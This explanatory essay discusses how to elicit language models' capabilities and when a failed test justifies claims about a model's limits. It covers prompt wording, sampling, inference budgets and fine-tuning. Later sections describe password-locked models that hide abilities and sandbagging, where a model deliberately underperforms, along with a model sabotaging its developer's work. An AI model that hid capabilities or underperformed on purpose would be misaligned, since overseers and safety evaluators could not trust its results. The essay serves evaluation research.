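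Finally, a rule can give away the answer. With the general rule about shared features, the model still has to find which classes share any. The hint "Inpatients and outpatients are both patients" identifies them, so success with it shows little more than that the model can copy the hint into a diagram. In another of their tests, Sha and colleagues asked models for details such as the exact dose used in a study. Supplying a document that stated these details raised scores from 0% to between 61% and 78%. The models clearly lacked those facts, but with the document they only had to find and repeat them.

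A program can search the rules for phrases that also occur in the tasks. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) uses such a check and notes that it misses answers restated in other words. Someone who knows the reference diagrams should also read the rules.

New tasks are a stronger safeguard. Chettupalli and Dingari planted the answers to 300 public examples in one set of instructions and generated new tasks for the test. Claude passed 12 of the 191 new tasks with the planted answers and 12 without them. For design work, the expert should write the rules before anyone chooses the tasks, and the same rules should be used for hospitals, libraries and banks. If the rules help only with the hospital task, they may contain part of its answer.

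## From a poor default result to a claim about limits

A tester who has only a default result may still want to conclude something about a model's limits. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored zero for abstraction whenever the prompt stated only the hospital task. The argument from that result to a limit has three premises:

1. GPT-4o-mini failed to produce the general class under this prompt.
2. The prompt was a fair test of whether it can.
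3. No other reasonable prompt would have changed the result.

If all three are true, GPT-4o-mini can't do abstraction, at least on this task.

Even the claim that the model failed depends on the scoring. A script may misread a correct answer, as probably happened when Gemma 3 12B seemed to gain 44 points from a role-play prompt. A scorer may also reject a sound design because it differs from the reference.

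A prompt is a fair test of an ability only if someone with that ability would show it in response. *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (Gwern, 2020) suggests imagining that the prompt arrived by email from a stranger, with no other context. A designer who received the hospital description that way, without being told how long the program would be in use, might well send back a flat diagram.

The premise about other prompts is the hardest to support, because it covers prompts that nobody has tried. It is false in this case, since GPT-4o-mini earned half marks for abstraction on the same task when given rules and worked examples. The default result was therefore not a fixed limit, though the examples may have taught the model the principle, so its success doesn't show what it knew beforehand.

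### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, spent much of 2020 testing OpenAI's GPT-3 and wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In a July 2020 post, which a commenter copied into the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), Gwern added that most apparent failures had disappeared after a change of prompt or settings. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in OpenAI's paper, but better prompts later raised the score above 70%.

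Gwern also describes a test by the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They had access only to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3, and they asked it many questions to find ones it got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave those questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. The game had been a poor stand-in for the model, but GPT-3 was likely to get some of them right anyway, because questions selected for one wrong answer will include some that the model usually gets right.

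Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, agrees that failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, but adds that one success is not strong evidence of a general skill either. The model may have memorised that example, or someone may have picked the best of many attempts. GPT-4o-mini might draw a correct Patient class because its training text contained a hospital diagram, yet fail to model a library. A success therefore proves that the model can produce that output, but it has to succeed on several unfamiliar tasks to show that it can do abstraction.

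Bowman takes some negative results seriously. Researchers who tried in good faith to get correct answers still found what looked like systematic weaknesses, for instance in handling negation.

### One model and all models

People often run together three claims that need very different evidence:

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini left out the general class under this prompt | Repeated runs and careful scoring | A scoring error |
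| GPT-4o-mini cannot produce the general class | Failure under many different prompts and stronger methods | Reliable success by GPT-4o-mini |
| Language models cannot produce it | Failure by the strongest models, and a reason that applies to all of them | Reliable success by any language model |

Argyle and colleagues use "overinterpretation" for treating a low-level fault, such as a bad prompt, as a fundamental incapacity of language models, and "underinterpretation" for the reverse mistake. The four root causes they distinguish call for different responses. If all language models share the limit, the researcher needs another kind of tool. If only one model has it, another may work. If alignment interferes, a carefully worded prompt is sometimes enough, but the researcher may need a different model or further training. If the prompt is poor, the researcher has to rewrite and retest it.

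It is easy to attribute a failure to the wrong cause. Argyle and colleagues give counting the letter R in "strawberry" as an example of a task that no language model can do. Models receive text in chunks that usually contain several letters, and Gwern had already listed this encoding among the four usual reasons for GPT-3's errors. A prompt that spells the word out letter by letter gets around much of the problem, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a model can count.

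Claims about all language models also become outdated quickly. Bowman notes that when a model consistently fails at a task, a new one trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale will often do it well. Argyle and colleagues want researchers to report the model, the date, the means of access, all settings and the full prompt, so that failures are easier to interpret later.

### How much the wording matters

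A single default prompt would be nearly worthless as a test if small changes of wording moved scores a lot. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods cause much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the same instructions. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. When another model read Gemma's written answers instead, accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

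(Hua and colleagues also say that the accuracy from written answers varied by 0.17. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, not 0.005, so the correct figure is probably 0.017.)

That comparison changes more than the scoring, because the model never writes an answer when a program reads its probabilities. The results on a set of mathematics problems are cleaner. The script there could recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the AI judge's.

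Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, the 12 wordings got either all right or all wrong answers, and the researchers conclude that wording has minimal impact. But for the other 27%, the answers were right with some wordings and wrong with others, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. The models always picked the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. The changes can mostly cancel out in an average over a thousand questions, but they still matter to someone with a single hospital task.

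The content of each task also stayed the same across the 12 versions, so they show how models respond to paraphrases but not what happens when a tester adds a rule, an example or a request for step-by-step reasoning.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found much greater sensitivity in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. These models write no answers that a script could misread. With about 40 prompts to choose from on each task, a tester could move any of the six small models to first place, including models that ranked last by default. The prompts were selected to favour a particular model, so the result shows how far selective prompting can distort a ranking of small models, and rankings normally move less than this.

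### In defence of the default result

A hospital manager who wants to know whether staff will get good diagrams from a chatbot has good reason to care about default results. Most people won't write out design principles first, and a model that needs them to is less useful. This justifies using the default prompt to measure usefulness, but it doesn't support a claim about what the model can do.

A single bare prompt also isn't always a good imitation of ordinary use. People complain about a poor first draft, add what they forgot to mention and try again. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to match the prompts and style of interaction to the intended use. It treats elicitation as relevant to tests of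 typical performance too, because evaluators still have to check that the results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

Another defence is that the prompt's author may deserve the credit when a model succeeds after heavy prompting. An early prompt told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real", and its answers seemed to show that it could recognise nonsense. Ernest Davis, one of the critics who used AI Dungeon, tried a version that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to several easy ones. The prompt had made GPT-3 reject questions more often, but it still did not reliably reject the right ones.

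New tasks show how much of a success comes from tailoring. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 20 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will typically score close to 50% by luck. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to divide their tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand.
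- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the other 20% to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

It calls failing to keep these separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since a tester with thousands of tasks needs a much smaller share for tuning.

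A prompt that works on new tasks may still contain its author's knowledge, as an injected rule does. If it does, the fair conclusion is that the model can do the work with that help.

### Stronger elicitation

Rewording a prompt is the mildest form of elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, lists several stronger ones. Evaluators can give the model tools such as a Python interpreter, generate many answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

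Repeated sampling is the simplest method to analyse. If the attempts are independent, a model that draws a good diagram only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of drawing at least one in 100 attempts. Someone must then find a good one among the 100. Finding a good output is easy for code that a program can test, but much harder for a class diagram.

Chance can also produce successes. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 94% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten tries, so one success in many attempts is good evidence only if guessing would rarely produce it.

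Repeating a test adds no evidence if the settings make every attempt the same. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion, describes tests run with the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at zero. GPT-3 then gave the same wrong answer every time, even where it would almost always have been right if the tester had sampled several answers and ranked them.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models gain from working longer and submitting repeatedly. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition they learned after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other they learned only that it had been saved.

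The larger budgets raised scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average score rose by 11.9 points when the budget increased from the usual 64,000 tokens to the new limit of 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, it rose by only 0.3 points, but testers already allowed up to about 16 million tokens there.

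On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't work through the options. But a person taking an exam isn't told after each attempt whether the answer is right, so some of the 25.2 points come from the feedback. The 9.3-point gain is generous too, because a trajectory counted as solved if any submission was right, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, scores fell on most benchmarks.

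Tool use raises a similar question about what to credit to the model. The models that couldn't list hundreds of Tower of Hanoi moves could write a program that lists them. Whether that counts as solving the puzzle depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a computer.

Fine-tuning goes further than any prompt because it changes the model's parameters. A tester could briefly train GPT-4o-mini on examples of good work, such as a few diagrams of shops and libraries that include general classes, and then ask for the hospital diagram. If a few examples were enough, the model probably had most of the ability already, since so few can't teach much. But it might have learned to add a general class to every diagram, so the new tasks should include some where a general class would be a mistake.

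### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

When a model fails a task, testers usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to elicit it, so they can't measure how often elicitation methods fail. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then try to elicit the ability without the password, knowing that the models had it.

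A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability in full. Training on one ability could bring out others, even ones behind a different password. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is an effective way to find hidden abilities in current models, but may be unreliable when good demonstrations don't exist, for example because the model is better at the task than any available person.

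These models are also counterexamples to the argument from a default failure. Each would fail an ordinary prompt repeatedly, with a stable score, even though it could do the task.

A method that works on planted cases may still miss those that arise naturally. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Training brought out hidden abilities there too, but the paper warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance driven by a model's own goals or reasoning. The exercise covered ten models and one team of investigators, and the paper gives no statistical guarantees. Even a method that misses about a quarter of such cases could get all ten models right. The tests also used questions with clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to recognise in open-ended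 tasks like software design.

### When a failure should count

Anyone who reports that a model failed a task may be told that they didn't elicit the ability well enough. If no result could ever answer that objection, nobody could test the claim that the ability exists. Gwern gives a partial answer by advising critics to vary the prompt, check the settings, look at where the answers go wrong and try different strategies before considering that language models may be unable to do the task. But Gwern doesn't say how much of this is enough. Bowman explains that the question stays open because no known procedure could have ruled out a surprise like GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, which users discovered only several months after the model's wide release.

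A claim about a model's limits should include the methods and effort used to test it, as in "GPT-4o-mini draws no general classes with these six methods and this much effort". A critic who thinks the effort was too small should then name an untried method and the gain they expect from it.

The tester also needs a rule for stopping, preferably one chosen before the results are in. A natural rule is to stop when more effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth of a score at the largest budget B as follows, where y is the score at a given budget:

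g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result g is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the trend continued. Growth counts as weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. By this measure, all six models were still improving at the budget limit on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but had levelled off on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

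McFadyen and colleagues use the threshold to describe their curves, and it would need changes to serve as a stopping rule. Each curve for Humanity's Last Exam comes from 500 attempts, so one extra success late in the run adds 0.2 points and leaves g below 1, but two raise it above 1. FrontierMath has only 12 problems and 60 attempts per curve, so a single late success adds 1.7 points. To stop at a plateau, a tester needs many more tasks, or an interval around g instead of a single value.

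A plateau also shows only that more of one kind of effort stopped helping. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score as a success, the success rate was 14.2 points higher for the best submission than for the first. Models got most of that gain within three submissions, so making a few attempts helped, but using more tokens after that added little.

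A tester can sometimes see the probability a model gives each possible answer, as well as whether its output is right. Gwern gave GPT-3 a parity task, where the answer is always 0 or 1, and found that the probabilities stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples the prompt contained. This is better evidence of a limit than a string of wrong answers, because a model that was starting to learn the task would have begun to favour the right answer.

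For class diagrams, a tester could commit in advance to a list of methods: rewordings, a stated purpose, rules, worked examples, feedback on a first draft and, where the developer allows it, fine-tuning. They would stop tuning when, say, three successive changes had each added less than two points on the tuning tasks. They would then run the best version once on new tasks, and try the same procedure on a model with a planted ability to see whether it can bring out that ability. If GPT-4o-mini still drew flat diagrams after that, it would be good evidence of a limit under current methods. A later success with a new method would narrow the claim, but it wouldn't mean the original test was careless.

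### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Much more is at stake when safety evaluators claim that a model can't do something. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its lower safety standard if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from defined thresholds. That is a claim about what the model can't do, and results from a default prompt would be very poor evidence for it, since people who want to misuse a model will try more than one prompt.

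Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause catastrophic harm. For the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work, the argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As that risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably combine several kinds of evidence, such as monitoring, limits on access, and assessments showing that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good assessment is.

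A refusal can look like inability, so the International Network tells evaluators to state whether safeguards against dangerous requests were on or off, and to describe any attempts to bypass them and what effect those attempts had.

AISI looks for the upper limit of what models can do, but also considers who would be using them. According to its 2025 protocol, malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A result that takes a team of specialists and millions of tokens is much more relevant to a well-funded group than to a lone amateur. Researchers at AISI report both negative and positive elicitation results internally, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

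In 2026 the institute's main concern was the amount of effort. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports, from work with the security company Irregular, that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

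The same report estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated this length by a factor of about six.

AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test ends. It now tests models at several compute budgets and reports how reliably they succeed at each one and how hard the tasks are. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing power still lets a model complete harder tasks. This is effectively a stopping rule, though it covers only computing power and not other kinds of effort.

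The International Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, to explain their final choice, and to report how much reasoning they allowed. With those records, an outsider can judge whether a failure came after a few prompts or hundreds. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't specify how much failed effort would justify concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability.
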